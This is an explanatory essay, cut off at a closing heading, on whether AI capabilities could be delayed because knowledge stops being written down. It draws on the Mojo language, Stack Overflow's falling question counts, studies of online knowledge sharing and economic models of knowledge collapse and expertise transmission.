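# Could AI capabilities be permanently delayed because the human knowledge they depend on is never written down?

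## What the question means and how AI systems use written human knowledge

Most of the knowledge in large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots like ChatGPT and Claude, comes from material that people wrote or measured for one another, such as encyclopaedia articles, textbooks, program code, scientific databases and answers on public forums. Each of these is a knowledge artifact, a lasting record of human knowledge that a model can learn from. People made most of these artifacts before language models existed, and for reasons other than training AI, so they may not keep making them. If nobody creates the artifacts that a future capability depends on, AI systems might acquire that capability late or never.

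The programming language Mojo is a small example. Its maker, Modular (2026), released version 1.0 on 11 August 2026, three years after the first public version and after many changes to the language. Modular's documentation page *Mojo AI skills* warns that many AI models learned from older versions and often write code that does not compile. A decade ago, a programmer stuck on such an error would probably have posted it on Stack Overflow, a public question-and-answer site, where the fix stayed available to other programmers and later to language models. The site received 1,442 new questions in July 2026, down from 207,204 in March 2014, according to PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026). Many Mojo users now ask a coding assistant instead, and the exchange stays in a private log. In *Are LLMs making StackOverflow irrelevant?*, an early 2025 issue of the Pragmatic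 Engineer newsletter, Gergely asked where future models would get their training data on coding questions, and had no clear answer.

Mojo has a small public record. Modular runs a forum, where a September 2026 question about compiling for graphics chips drew five replies, and nearly 200 outside contributors have added code to the language's open standard library. To work around the limited material, the company publishes "skills", short files that a coding assistant loads while it works, and a server through which the assistant can search the current manual. One skill, *mojo-syntax*, on skills.sh, includes the instruction "Always follow this skill over pretrained knowledge." Larson (2026), in *Translating to Mojo via AI Agents*, reports that Modular picked five community projects at random, installed the skills and told Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 to update each project to the newest version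 of Mojo. All five then built correctly. However, Modular was testing its own product on only five projects, and a program that builds can still behave incorrectly.

Independent programmers expect roughly the same, though. Willison (2025) argued that the essentials of many new languages fit into a few thousand tokens (words or fragments of words), and that models should handle them well, especially if they can check their code with a compiler. Ronacher (2026), in *A Language For Agents*, considers it obvious that coding agents do far better with languages that were in their training data, but still expects more new languages to appear. The effect of having little written knowledge therefore depends on the stage of a model's training or use at which that knowledge would have been needed.

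### Where human knowledge enters a model

It comes in at four points. The largest is pre-training, in which a model learns to predict very large amounts of text. The model sees a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token; training then shifts its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that the token which really came next gets a higher probability. For a text of N tokens, the quantity that training drives down is

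L = −(1/N) Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

where xₜ is the token at position t. A fact that appears in no text adds nothing to this sum. A model can still arrive at such a fact by inference from what did appear, but pre-training exerts no direct pull towards it. The model that comes out of this stage is the base model. Companies draw on much the same stock for it: *AI and The Enclosure of the Scientific Commons* (2026) notes that they all reuse the same public collections, such as the web archive Common Crawl, while they spend more and more on data of their own.

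Quantity matters here because models have low sample efficiency, the term for how little data a learner needs to acquire a skill. A student may grasp a technique from one good paper. A model usually needs the technique in many settings, and Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) makes the point with the Transformer, the design underlying today's language models: models master it from a mass of blog posts, tutorials, forum answers and code, and the original paper alone would not have been enough. (Forethought is a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI.)

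*Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) describes what developers usually do after pre-training. They first add supervised learning, in which the model imitates human demonstrations, then preference optimisation, which moves it towards answers that people or other models rate higher, and reinforcement learning. The demonstrations can be expensive. Forethought mentions that OpenAI has reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models step by step, because the finished spreadsheets in circulation do not show how they were made.

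In reinforcement learning (RL), by contrast, the model tries a task, a verifier scores the attempt, and training adjusts the model towards the attempts that scored well. The verifier can be a test suite, a proof checker, a game's rules or a grader, and a task setting that comes with one is called an RL environment. For the open model family in *Apertus 1.5* (2026), software checks answers to maths problems against known solutions and runs code against test cases, rewarding the code only if it passes every test. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a single RL stage that covers a much wider range of tasks, including terminal commands, office work, search and questions about long documents. The model makes 16 attempts at each task.

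Its training method, a variant of an algorithm with the name GRPO, grades each attempt against the others in its group. In the standard form, attempt i with score rᵢ receives the weight

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's scores) / (standard deviation of the group's scores),

and the model moves towards attempts with positive weights and away from those with negative ones. If all 16 attempts fail an all-or-nothing test, every score equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the task. So the model needs enough skill at the start to succeed sometimes, and it normally gets that skill from human text.

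RL environments also depend on people's work. RL is the obvious candidate to replace missing text because nobody has to write out how to solve a task, but people still wrote the maths problems, the answers and the tests. In some environments, a model has to rebuild software that programmers had already built. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, found in interviews about RL environments that office workflows, such as filing reports or manipulating spreadsheets, had become a major area of growth. Building a report-filing task requires somebody who knows what a correctly filed report looks like.

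The last way in, which Modular uses, is in-context learning, where a model learns from material supplied while it is in use, with no change to its weights. This needs far less text per skill than pre-training does, but it is unreliable. *CL-bench* (2026) tested it with 500 documents or sets of documents containing knowledge new to the models, and 1,899 tasks that required that knowledge. In February the best model tested, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7% of the tasks. *Learning to Learn from Context* (September 2026) still reports scores of about 24% for several newer models on its main test of the same ability. Its remedy was to train on synthetic data, meaning data produced by a model. The pipeline rewrites public documents so that a model cannot answer questions about them from memory, and a stronger model writes the answers. The training improved the use of documents but slightly lowered scores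 on a test of factual recall, from 20.9 to 18.7, so getting better at using documents does not necessarily improve recall. The pipeline used no human labels, but it started from documents that people had written.

Modular's skill files likewise exist because people at Modular knew the language and wrote guidance down. The files take the place of thousands of forum answers. In-context learning reduces how much written material a model needs, but the model still needs some unless it can work out the missing facts itself, for instance by running a compiler and reading the errors.

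### How an artifact can fail to exist

Knowledge artifacts can be missing for four quite different reasons, and each calls for a different repair.

- People stop writing in public. The knowledge exists and somebody would once have posted it, but a chatbot now answers the question in private.
- The knowledge stays tacit, meaning that people have a skill and use it but have not written it down. Mechanize's *Sweatshop data is over* calls the tacit knowledge of subject experts the bottleneck to further AI progress. Mechanize sells RL environments, so it has an interest in that diagnosis, but the examples are easy to find: a senior researcher's sense of which experiment is worth running seldom reaches a methods section.
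- Nobody made the measurement. Robotics suffers from this, since for most manual work no one ever recorded the movements. IBM's *The data gap that’s holding back robotics* describes graduate students who drive robots around in rented vans to collect such records, and reports that the data company Scale AI gathered more than 100,000 hours of them within a year.
- The technique is too new to have a literature. There is nothing to collect and hardly anyone to interview, which would also be the position of an AI system that had just invented a method of its own.

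The question of permanent delay concerns records that nobody kept, which differ from records that exist but that AI developers can't get. Banks' internal models, hospitals' records and companies' source code all exist, but many firms refuse to let AI developers train on them. Forethought observes that a promise never to train on customers' data is currently the winning sales pitch for business AI. Payment, new laws or greater trust can open these records to developers. A developer can later license a withheld archive and get all of it at once, but if nobody kept an archive, money can only pay people to start one.

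Chatbot conversations fall between the two. When a Mojo user pastes an error into an assistant instead of posting it publicly, the public archive loses an entry, but the assistant's operator may hold a record of the error, the suggested fix and perhaps the user's report that it worked. Nobody else has that record, and the operator's use of it may be limited only by its terms of service.

### Quantity, quality and coverage

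A missing artifact matters for AI progress only where there is a data bottleneck, meaning that more or better data would speed up progress more than additional compute (processing power for training and running models). Forethought divides these bottlenecks into three types and credits the breakdown to Herbie Bradley.

Data quantity is how much data there is of a known kind. More articles like those already in Wikipedia would increase it. Data quality is how skilled the work in the data is. Expert step-by-step solutions to hard maths problems would raise it if the existing solutions were mediocre. Data coverage is which skills and facts appear in the data at all. If no training text explains how to operate the machines in a particular factory, a model lacks coverage of that skill, even if its training data includes many other texts about factories.

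The worry about unwritten knowledge is mostly about coverage, meaning whether the text contains a given fact at all. If people had stopped posting about Python, a language with decades of public code and discussion, the main loss would have been a modest quantity of text. The same lack of posts about Mojo 1.0 would leave a gap in coverage, because the older posts describe syntax that no longer works. AI developers can stretch a limited quantity of text by training on it several times or by having a model rephrase it, but neither method supplies a fact that the text never contained.

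### What counts as a delay

For any capability, let the delay be the date on which AI systems acquire it without the artifact minus the date on which they would have acquired it with the artifact, other things equal:

D = T(without) − T(with).

Researchers can only ever observe one of the two dates, so every estimate of D depends on a comparison with something else: a similar field that had its archive, an experiment that deliberately withholds data, or a model of the economy. A single value of D is also weak evidence about whether a delay is permanent, which has to be judged by tracking D across a series of capabilities. The table shows three capabilities that would have arrived in 2030, 2032 and 2034 with the artifact in place. The dates are invented.

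| Kind of delay | First capability (2030) | Second (2032) | Third (2034) | D over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closing | 2032 | 2033 | 2034 | 2, 1, 0 years |
| Fixed | 2032 | 2034 | 2036 | 2, 2, 2 years |
| Growing | 2032 | 2035 | 2038 | 2, 3, 4 years |
| Never arrives | – | – | – | no finite value |

A closing delay is made up by later progress. A fixed delay shifts every later capability by the same amount, and a growing delay widens over time. If the capability never arrives, the delay D is infinite. "Permanently delayed" can mean any of these except a closing delay, and the stakes differ greatly among them. With a fixed delay of two years, AI systems would still eventually do everything they would have done without it. The claim that a capability will never arrive concerns what is possible at all, and it needs much stronger evidence.

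AI progress can also be slowed by missing data and still accelerate. Forethought accepts that a lack of human data might make every step of AI progress take, say, 50% longer, but says each step could still be quicker than the one before. If the steps would have taken four years, two years, one year and so on, they now take six years, three years and one and a half years. The total delay is two years after the first step, three after the second and three and a half after the third, and it approaches four years but never reaches it. If every step would instead have taken four years, the same 50% adds two years each time, and the delay grows without limit. Whether the delay levels off therefore depends on the pace of the rest of AI research as well as on the missing data.

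The claim that a missing artifact permanently delays a capability needs four things to hold together:

1. The artifact is missing, and stays missing for as long as it matters.
2. The capability needs it, so that a model with ample compute and all the other data would still fall short.
3. No substitute works, whether RL, synthetic data, paid experts or a short document read during use.
4. Later progress does not make up the lost time.

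The claim needs all four conditions to hold, so giving each a 70% chance, assuming the ones before it held, puts the whole claim at about 24%. Mojo seems to fail the condition about substitutes. If Larson's five projects are at all typical, a few files of guidance and a compiler's error messages provide most of what a large archive of questions would have. But a compiler rejects bad code within seconds and usually points to the faulty line, and most unwritten knowledge has no comparable check.

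## Observations of public knowledge sites since ChatGPT

Stack Overflow is the easiest place to check whether people have stopped writing in public, because anyone can query its database for the number of questions posted each month. Programmers posted 969 questions in September 2026, according to KIberblick's *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (2026), an article on a German site for IT professionals.

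| Month | New questions |
|---|---|
| March 2014 (peak) | 207,169 |
| November 2022 (release of ChatGPT) | 109,120 |
| December 2024 | 17,915 |
| December 2025 | 4,166 |
| September 2026 | 969 |

These counts change slightly with each query because the database excludes deleted posts, and users and moderators keep deleting more. The July 2026 count that PPC Land reported, for instance, had fallen to 1,175 by late October. Posts from older months have had longer to be deleted, so the true decline is probably steeper than the table suggests.

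ChatGPT cannot explain all of the decline in Stack Overflow questions, because the monthly count had already dropped by 47% between its 2014 peak and the month of ChatGPT's release. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Stack overflow is almost dead* (2025) dates the decline from 2014, when moderators began closing questions faster. Its author stopped asking questions around then because the site felt unwelcoming. Annual totals peaked later, in 2016, at 2.18 million questions. But the decline sped up after ChatGPT's release. Monthly questions had taken more than eight years to fall by nearly half, then fell 84% from that level in about two years.

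Models can still learn from Stack Overflow's existing archive of roughly 24 million questions and 36 million answers, which makes up a large part of the public stock of training text. *Good Question!* (Wachs, Röseler and colleagues, 2026) notes that Stack Exchange, the network of question-and-answer sites that includes Stack Overflow, supplies about 3.4 times as much text as Wikipedia to The Pile, a public collection for pre-training. But additions to the archive have nearly stopped, and answers about new tools and versions can only come from additions.

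### How much of the fall ChatGPT caused

Stack Overflow was already declining before ChatGPT, so isolating ChatGPT's effect requires an estimate of what would have happened to the site without ChatGPT. Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024), in *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms*, based their estimate on four similar sites that they expected ChatGPT to affect less. They chose Mathematics Stack Exchange and the research-level MathOverflow because the free version of ChatGPT was then poor at advanced maths. They chose the Russian-language Stack Overflow and Segmentfault, a Chinese programming site, because OpenAI did not officially offer ChatGPT in Russia or China.

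They then compared weekly posts (questions and answers together) from January 2022 to May 2023, using a method called difference-in-differences:

log(Postsₚₜ) = αₚ + λₜ + β · Treatedₚₜ + εₚₜ.

αₚ accounts for the normal size of site p, λₜ accounts for anything that affected all the sites in week t, such as a holiday, and εₚₜ is the error. Treatedₚₜ equals 1 for Stack Overflow in the weeks after ChatGPT's release and 0 otherwise, so β measures how much Stack Overflow changed relative to the other sites after the release. The method assumes that the sites would otherwise have moved in parallel, which they roughly did before the release.

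The estimate of β was −0.163, which corresponds to an average fall of about 15% over the six months. The gap widened as people adopted ChatGPT and reached about 25% by the end of April 2023. Questions alone fell by an average of 10%, though the statistical evidence for this was weaker.

Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues treat the 25% as a lower bound. Some Russian and Chinese programmers reached ChatGPT through VPNs, and some mathematicians presumably used it too, so the comparison sites may also have lost posts to ChatGPT, which would make the loss at Stack Overflow look smaller. They also chose not to extend the estimate beyond the first half of 2023. By 2024 good models were available in Russia and China and could do much more mathematics, so the comparison sites no longer showed what would have happened without AI. The best causal estimate therefore covers only six months and the loss of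 a quarter of the posts. Most of the collapse came later, when there was nothing comparable left to measure it against.

The share of posts with negative votes did not fall in those first months, which suggests that ChatGPT was not mainly replacing bad questions. Relative to the comparison sites, posting fell by only 8% among first-time posters, a little over 20% among people with 1 to 100 earlier posts, and about 15% among experts with more than 100. Experienced users and experts reduced their answers more than their questions. Burtch, Lee and Chen (2024) had earlier found a sharp drop among new users instead, and del Rio-Chanona and colleagues leave that disagreement open.

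### Which questions disappeared

Votes are a crude guide to a question's content, because readers may vote up a simple question that thousands share and ignore a hard one that few people understand. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined the content directly in *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, using 2.27 million Stack Overflow questions about 30 programming languages from November 2020 to November 2025. They measured how difficult the questions were and how much material on the same subject the site already had when ChatGPT appeared.

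A language model classified a random sample of 54,600 Python questions, 30 from each day, as basic, intermediate or advanced. Before ChatGPT, basic questions averaged 33% of the total. Three years later they had fallen to 6.7%, while advanced questions had risen from 15% to 53.8%.

It would be easy to conclude that people now ask more hard questions. They almost certainly ask fewer, because these are shares of a rapidly shrinking total. Multiplying the shares by KIberblick's monthly totals gives a rough idea of the numbers:

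| Difficulty | Share before ChatGPT | Share three years later | Rough number, Nov 2022 | Rough number, Dec 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 33.5% | 6.7% | 36,500 | 280 |
| Intermediate | 53.3% | 35.1% | 58,200 | 1,460 |
| Advanced | 15% | 53.8% | 16,400 | 2,240 |

The calculation applies the Python shares to the whole site, and the published shares don't add up to exactly 100%, so the results are approximate. Advanced questions fell by about 86% and basic ones by more than 99%. The loss of advanced questions looks smaller when measured against the decline that was already under way. Han and colleagues estimate that total volume ended about 80% below its earlier trend. With 3.6 times the share of advanced questions, there would be about 28% fewer of them than the trend implied.

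The difficulty ratings are also less reliable than the percentages suggest. Four trained people rated 324 questions, and all four agreed on only 124. Han and colleagues checked the language model against those 124, which are presumably the clear cases, so the check reveals little about how well it rates the ambiguous majority. A second language model gave a similar pattern, which supports the ratings somewhat, but the two models could share a bias.

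The paper's other measure of difficulty, cyclomatic complexity, requires no judgement. It counts the decision points in a piece of code, such as conditions and loops. Across the 13 languages with enough code to analyse, it ended about 4.9% above its earlier trend. This agrees in direction with the ratings, but the change is small compared with the share of advanced questions, which more than tripled. Some of the increase in complexity may not reflect harder problems, because programmers now often get stuck on code that an AI assistant wrote, and that code may be longer and have more branches than a beginner's. Stack Overflow bans AI-written content but cannot enforce the ban perfectly.

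Questions tended to fall faster where more material already existed, a result that bears more directly on missing knowledge. Han and colleagues sorted the Python questions into 50 topics and compared the ten most common before ChatGPT with the ten rarest. The common topics, such as loops and numerical arrays, initially made up about 35% of all questions and lost share. The rare ones, which included the data-streaming system Kafka and several testing tools, made up about 8% and gained share. No such shift appeared between 2019 and 2022. The pattern was similar across programming languages. All 30 lost questions, and those with the largest archives tended to lose them faster, although archive size accounted for only 23% of the variation between languages.

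One would expect this if people stop posting where a chatbot already gives good answers. If that explanation is right, the site has mostly lost volume in areas where models already perform well, and the range of topics it covers has suffered less. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found a similar pattern in the first six months, and saw it as a limited reason for optimism about niche languages.

These findings are less reassuring than they seem, for two reasons. First, shares again rose while numbers fell. If the rare topics had doubled their share while the whole site shrank by 96%, they would still have lost more than 90% of their questions, and a niche tool that once drew ten questions a month might now draw one or none. Second, the claim that the loss of easy questions was almost entirely in data-rich subjects is weaker than it sounds. After ChatGPT, the share of basic questions fell by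 an extra 0.13 percentage points a week among questions with common tags and by an extra 0.11 points among those with rare tags. Han and colleagues count only the first change as real because the second was not statistically significant, but the rare tags cover so few questions that even a real change would be hard to detect.

People still ask about new subjects on the site. Questions tagged with OpenAI's programming interface rose nearly 19-fold, from 0.008% to 0.150% of the total, but that is only about one question in 670.

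### Reddit, Wikipedia and the rest of Stack Exchange

Other sites have held up much better. According to Wachs and colleagues, Burtch, Lee and Chen found no comparable drop in Reddit's programming communities over the same early period, and linked this to the stronger social ties there. Han and colleagues interpret the result as evidence that AI displaces knowledge production but not ordinary online socialising. But these were programming communities, so some of the activity that continued was surely people helping one another with code. The finding fits better with the view that people keep asking questions in places where they enjoy the company.

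The change has been milder on Wikipedia. Han and colleagues cite Lyu and colleagues (2025) as finding that growth in views and edits stagnated after ChatGPT, especially on subjects that AI can readily cover. Even so, editors still add text every day. PPC Land reports that human traffic fell 8% over a year, but readers can leave long before editors do.

Some of the missing Stack Overflow posts may have moved elsewhere. In ITPro's *If it would go away tomorrow, I wouldn't even notice it* (2026), a freelance developer says he used to visit Stack Overflow ten times a day and now usually ends up on GitHub Issues, where the makers of a piece of software discuss its problems in public. Future readers can still see posts there, and an answer from the software's developers may well be better than a stranger's. The Pragmatic Engineer expects developers to gather on Discord or WhatsApp as well, where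 search engines and crawlers would find little. Nobody has yet measured how many questions went to each of these places.

People who still use online knowledge communities say they bring their harder problems there. Pang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Decline of Online Knowledge Communities*, surveyed 217 people and interviewed 11. They found that people use AI for convenience but turn to other people when a question is complex, ambiguous or a matter of trust. Participants were recruited partly through Reddit and the Chinese site Zhihu, so the sample leans towards people who never left such sites. Stack Overflow makes a similar claim in a reply to its critics, quoted at length in Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026). It reports that 64% of respondents to its 2026 survey said they visit less often for simple questions, and that some said they ask more advanced ones. Stack Overflow's *The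 results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) puts the number of respondents at more than 30,000. The company sells its archive as training data, so it has an obvious interest in making this claim. These self-reports also have to be reconciled with the fact that the site receives only about 32 questions a day.

Evidence is mixed on whether a site can win its contributors back. By April 2023, 18 Stack Exchange communities had banned AI-written answers. *The Double-edged Effect of Banning Generative AI on Online Question-and-Answer Communities* (Ma, He and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 of them with 85 matched communities that had no ban, over the four months after ChatGPT's release. The bans raised the number of questions by about 13%, but the share of questions that got an accepted answer within eight hours fell by 3.3 percentage points, from a base of roughly 17%. Both effects came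 from communities outside science and technology, where the paper suggests people care more about hearing from a human. Technical communities showed no significant change.

The busiest week in that sample had only about 525 questions, far below Stack Overflow's volume at the time, so the study evidently excludes Stack Overflow, the largest site. Ma and colleagues cite Wang and Zheng (2024), who looked mainly at Stack Overflow and found that both questions and answers declined after it banned AI answers. Such a ban therefore seems unlikely to restore technical archives.

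Encouragement works a little better, or at least it did before ChatGPT. Between June and October 2022, Wachs and colleagues gave anonymous upvotes to randomly chosen new questions on Stack Overflow and followed 22,856 users. Within four weeks, 28.8% of those who got an upvote had asked another question, compared with 27.1% of the rest, and 18.4% had answered somebody else's question, compared with 16.3%. Much of the effect on answering arose because the upvote made the question more visible, which brought in a reply. People who receive help are apparently more inclined to give it. If so, the decline may reinforce itself, because when fewer people answer, fewer are helped and go on to answer others. Han and colleagues also fear that volunteers will lose their motive once chatbots do most of the helping, a risk of collapse that Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) have modelled.

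### Pages that exist but that AI developers may not collect

Website owners can also keep their pages public but tell AI developers' crawlers, which collect web pages in bulk, not to access them. Longpre and colleagues audited about 14,000 web domains for *Consent in Crisis* (2024). They found that within a year owners had fully restricted roughly 5% of all the text in C4, a widely used training collection, and more than 28% of the text from its most actively maintained sources. The second figure matters more for future models because new facts tend to appear on well-maintained sites.

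Some owners have since sold access to the same pages or sued over their use. PPC Land reports that Reddit sued Anthropic in June 2025 for allegedly training on its content without permission, and that Reddit earned 36 million dollars from data licensing in one quarter. Stack Overflow partnered with OpenAI in 2024, although its posts carry a Creative Commons licence that makes them harder to withhold.

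Crawler restrictions can slow down developers who will not pay, and they probably favour the richest companies. But the restricted pages still exist, and developers can license them later, which they cannot do with questions that nobody posted.

### Lost posts and lost knowledge

The studies count posts, but fewer posts do not always mean less public knowledge. Suppose 1,000 programmers hit the same error. On Stack Overflow before ChatGPT, perhaps five would have asked about it, a moderator would have marked some of those questions as duplicates, and one good answer would have served everyone. If all 1,000 now ask a chatbot, the site has five fewer questions, but the public has lost at most one answer, and no knowledge if the manual already explains the error.

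It is unclear how many posts were redundant in this way. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues cite an estimate that duplicates make up only 3% of posts, and conclude that duplicates are unlikely to explain their result. But 3% is a lower bound on redundancy, because two questions can differ enough in wording and detail to avoid being labeled duplicates and still teach a model much the same thing.

There is a good argument that models did not need most of the lost posts. People who get a working answer from a chatbot have no reason to post, so the first questions to disappear are those models could already answer. The shift away from common topics supports this. If this were the only effect, the public record would mostly lose text that repeats what models have already learned, and the remaining questions would be concentrated in areas where models fail.

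The argument has gaps, however. A user may accept an answer that is wrong or that breaks with the next version. KIberblick points out that a Stack Overflow thread, unlike a private chat, carried a date and often a comment warning that the fix no longer worked after a certain release. A chatbot may also work out a new answer from a manual, error messages and failed attempts supplied by the user. Unless somebody publishes that answer or the operator trains on the log, the next model has to work it out again. The hard questions that people still post also need someone to answer them, and the most experienced users were already answering less in early 2023.

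Stack Overflow is trying to capture some of this knowledge with a new beta service where AI agents share what they have learned and check one another's solutions. Whether such a record could replace answers that people tested depends on how good the agents' checks are.

None of these studies trained or tested a model, so they cannot show that missing posts made any model worse. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues predict that falling production of open data will limit future models, but their data cannot confirm this. A direct test would take programming libraries released at different times, match them on the quality of their manuals and the amount of public code, and compare how well models use libraries with many archived questions and those with few. Tracking model performance after 2022 would not be enough to isolate the effect of missing posts, because developers also changed the amount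 of compute, the training methods and the private data during those years.

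## Economic models in which shared knowledge stops growing

Researchers have turned to models to study where the decline will end, since this can't be learned from counts of posts. The oldest argument predates chatbots. In 2015 Dario Taraborelli, who led research at the foundation that runs Wikipedia, gave a talk on search engines that answer a question directly instead of linking to a page. His abstract, on Stanford SNAP's *Invited Speakers* page, gives the example of the lifespan of goats (15 to 18 years). The idea became known as the paradox of reuse. Wikipedia's content improves other services, which then give people less reason to visit Wikipedia.

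In December 2022, the blogger nmvg applied the argument to ChatGPT in *The Paradox of Reuse, Language Models Edition*. If one in 100 people who search for a programming answer goes on to contribute to a forum, and a chatbot answers all 100, the forum loses that contributor. But the post also cites an estimate that 99.98% of Wikipedia's readers never edit, so we can't tell from the paradox alone how far contributions will fall.

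### The knowledge-collapse model

*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) describes conditions under which contributions to shared knowledge fall to zero. It distinguishes general knowledge, such as how a disease works, from context-specific knowledge, such as one patient's symptoms. The two are complements, so each makes the other more useful. In the model, context-specific knowledge has no value by itself. For example, a doctor who records every symptom but doesn't understand the disease cannot treat it.

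People acquire both kinds through the same effort. A programmer who tracks down a rare bug mainly wants a working system, but also learns something that would help other programmers, and this by-product is the "thin" public signal. Each person's contribution to it is too small to affect their own results, so nobody considers it when deciding how much effort to make. AI advice covers only the individual case, which was people's reason for making the effort.

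The model measures knowledge as precision, which is one divided by the variance of a person's error. Let X be the shared stock of general knowledge and Y what a person knows about their own case. The chance that a judgement is close enough to be useful is p(X) = 2Φ(√X) − 1, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. In slightly simplified notation, a person's expected payoff is

U = a·p(X) + b·p(X)·p(Y) − eᵅ/α.

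Here a is the value of general knowledge alone, b is the extra value of having both kinds, e is effort, and α (greater than 1) sets how steeply the cost of effort rises. Precision about one's own case is

Y = y₀ + c·e + A,

where y₀ is what the person knows without trying, c is how much each unit of effort teaches, and A is the accuracy of the AI's advice. People choose the effort at which the marginal gain equals the marginal cost:

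b·c·p(X)·p′(Y) = e^(α−1),

where p′ is the slope of p. The slope flattens as Y rises, so better AI advice reduces effort. A larger shared stock X increases effort, because understanding one's own case is worth more to someone who understands the general subject.

The stock then changes from one period to the next:

Xₜ₊₁ = 1 / [1/(Xₜ + g·n·eₜ) + v].

Here n is the number of people who pool what they learn, g is how much general knowledge each unit of effort yields, and v is how much the world changes between periods, as new diseases, treatments or software versions appear. Without new effort, the stock of knowledge in this model shrinks because old knowledge describes the present less and less well, not because anyone forgets it. If v were zero, the stock could never fall, which suggests that collapse is a much greater risk in software than in mathematics.

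### Two stable outcomes and a tipping point

The stock stays level when people supply exactly as much new knowledge as ageing removes, which requires

g·n·e = vX² / (1 − vX).

Whether they supply enough depends on the elasticity of effort, 1/(α − 1), which is the percentage by which effort changes when its marginal reward changes by 1%. When X is very small, the renewal needed is proportional to X², while effort is proportional to X raised to half the elasticity. If the elasticity is above 4, effort falls faster than the renewal needed, so a small stock keeps shrinking. If it is below 4, even a small stock recovers to a single positive level, although better AI lowers that level.

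An elasticity of 4 is a strong response. It means that a 10% cut in the reward reduces effort by about a third.

The table shows an example with an elasticity of 10. Its parameters are invented to make the effect easy to see (a = 0, b = 1, y₀ = 1, c = 4, α = 1.1, v = 0.2 and g·n = 60).

| Shared stock X | Renewal needed | Renewal supplied without AI | Renewal supplied with AI (A = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
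| 0.25 | 0.013 | 0.003 | 0.0004 |
| 0.5 | 0.056 | 0.061 | 0.009 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.13 |
| 2 | 1.33 | 2.06 | 0.74 |
| 3 | 4.50 | 2.88 | 1.26 |

Without AI, people contribute enough for the stock to grow whenever it is between about 0.48 and 2.5. The stock has two stable steady states, zero and 2.5, with a tipping point at 0.48. A community that starts above 0.48 ends up at 2.5, where people judge the general question correctly 89% of the time, while one that starts below 0.48 drifts towards zero.

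AI advice with an accuracy of 0.1 raises the tipping point to about 0.84 and lowers the upper steady state to about 2.0. At an accuracy of roughly 0.14, the two meet and disappear, and above that threshold collapse is the only outcome. The last column shows such a case, in which renewal falls short at every level of the stock. This AI only raises the chance that someone who makes no effort judges their own case correctly from 68% to 73%. The threshold is so low because people in the illustration are extremely responsive.

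Collapse would also be gradual. If all effort stopped, a knowledge stock of 2.5 would halve in two periods, but it would take 18 periods to fall to a tenth of its starting level and would never reach zero.

Acemoglu and colleagues consider limiting AI's accuracy because very accurate AI can hurt people, even though moderately accurate AI helps them. The MIT Stone Center's plain-language summary, *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), describes a temporary moratorium on AI advice while the public stock of knowledge recovers, followed by a permanent cap on accuracy. Companies seem unlikely to agree to either.

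### Better pooling and knowledge from machines

Better pooling is easier to defend. If more people share what they learn, through forums, open repositories or professional networks, the same effort renews more of the stock of shared knowledge. A larger n raises the upper steady state, lowers the tipping point and lets the community withstand more accurate AI. But in a very large community, each doubling of n raises the AI accuracy it can withstand by only a fixed amount.

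AI could also improve pooling, for instance by summarising what thousands of people have found. Acemoglu and colleagues add this effect to their model and still find that the stock falls towards zero as AI accuracy increases without limit, provided pooling doesn't improve too quickly with accuracy.

Their synthetic-data extension matters more for the question of permanence. The basic model assumes that only human effort adds general knowledge. The extension adds an amount s each period from machines:

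Xₜ₊₁ = 1 / [1/(Xₜ + g·n·eₜ + s) + v].

If s is above zero, the stock of knowledge can no longer stay at zero, because machines add to it even when people do not. In the illustration with AI accuracy at 0.2, setting s to 0.05 stops the decline at about 0.52. People then judge the general question correctly 53% of the time, compared with 89% before AI. That loss is large and lasting, but some shared knowledge remains. The stock can vanish only if machines contribute nothing, but Acemoglu and colleagues name games and formal proofs as areas where automatic checks let AI produce new knowledge.

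They hold s constant while AI advice improves, which is questionable. Kallel and El Louadi (2026) let the machine contribution grow with AI accuracy in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*. The shared stock can then rise as AI improves, if machines add more knowledge than people stop contributing. They point to AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts protein structures, as an existing source of public knowledge. AI might also help people write up their findings, so that each hour of effort adds more to the public stock. Neither paper estimates the size of these contributions, so even the direction of the overall effect is uncertain.

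### Expertise that nobody passes on

Pooling does little for tacit knowledge, which people mostly learn by working beside someone who has it. Ide (2025), in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, models a workforce in which everyone spends one period as a novice and the next as an expert. A novice becomes exactly as skilled as the expert they worked for. Each active expert needs several novices for routine tasks, so the best experts pass their skill to several people while the weakest train nobody. Average skill rises as a result, and in the long run output grows each period by the factor

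1 + growth rate = k^θ,

where k is the number of novices per expert and θ, between 0 and 1, measures how common exceptional skill is at the top of the range.

Automating entry-level tasks lowers k, so the best experts hire fewer novices. The other novices find jobs with weaker experts, learn less, and later teach less. Growth slows even if the total number of entry-level jobs stays the same.

In one of Ide's numerical examples, automation reduces k from 1.7 to 1.2, with θ at 0.5. Output immediately jumps by 68%, partly because machines do routine tasks better and partly because displacing novices allows more experts to produce. But growth drops from about 30% to 10% per period, and by the third period output is slightly lower than it would have been without automation.

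Expertise keeps growing in this example, but reaching any given level takes about 2.9 times as long, so the delay grows too. The delay is in human skill, but it could also affect AI developers who hope to replace missing text by paying experts to demonstrate their work, because they would have fewer excellent experts to hire.

Ide also shows how the result can reverse. If automation frees enough of the best experts' time, they may take on more projects and train more novices in total. New kinds of work for novices would have the same effect. The early employment evidence points to displacement. Ide cites Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), who found that firms adopting generative AI reduced junior employment by 9% relative to other firms. But Ide's main claim is that novices end up with weaker mentors, and the employment studies do not track where the displaced juniors went.

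### Where the freed effort goes

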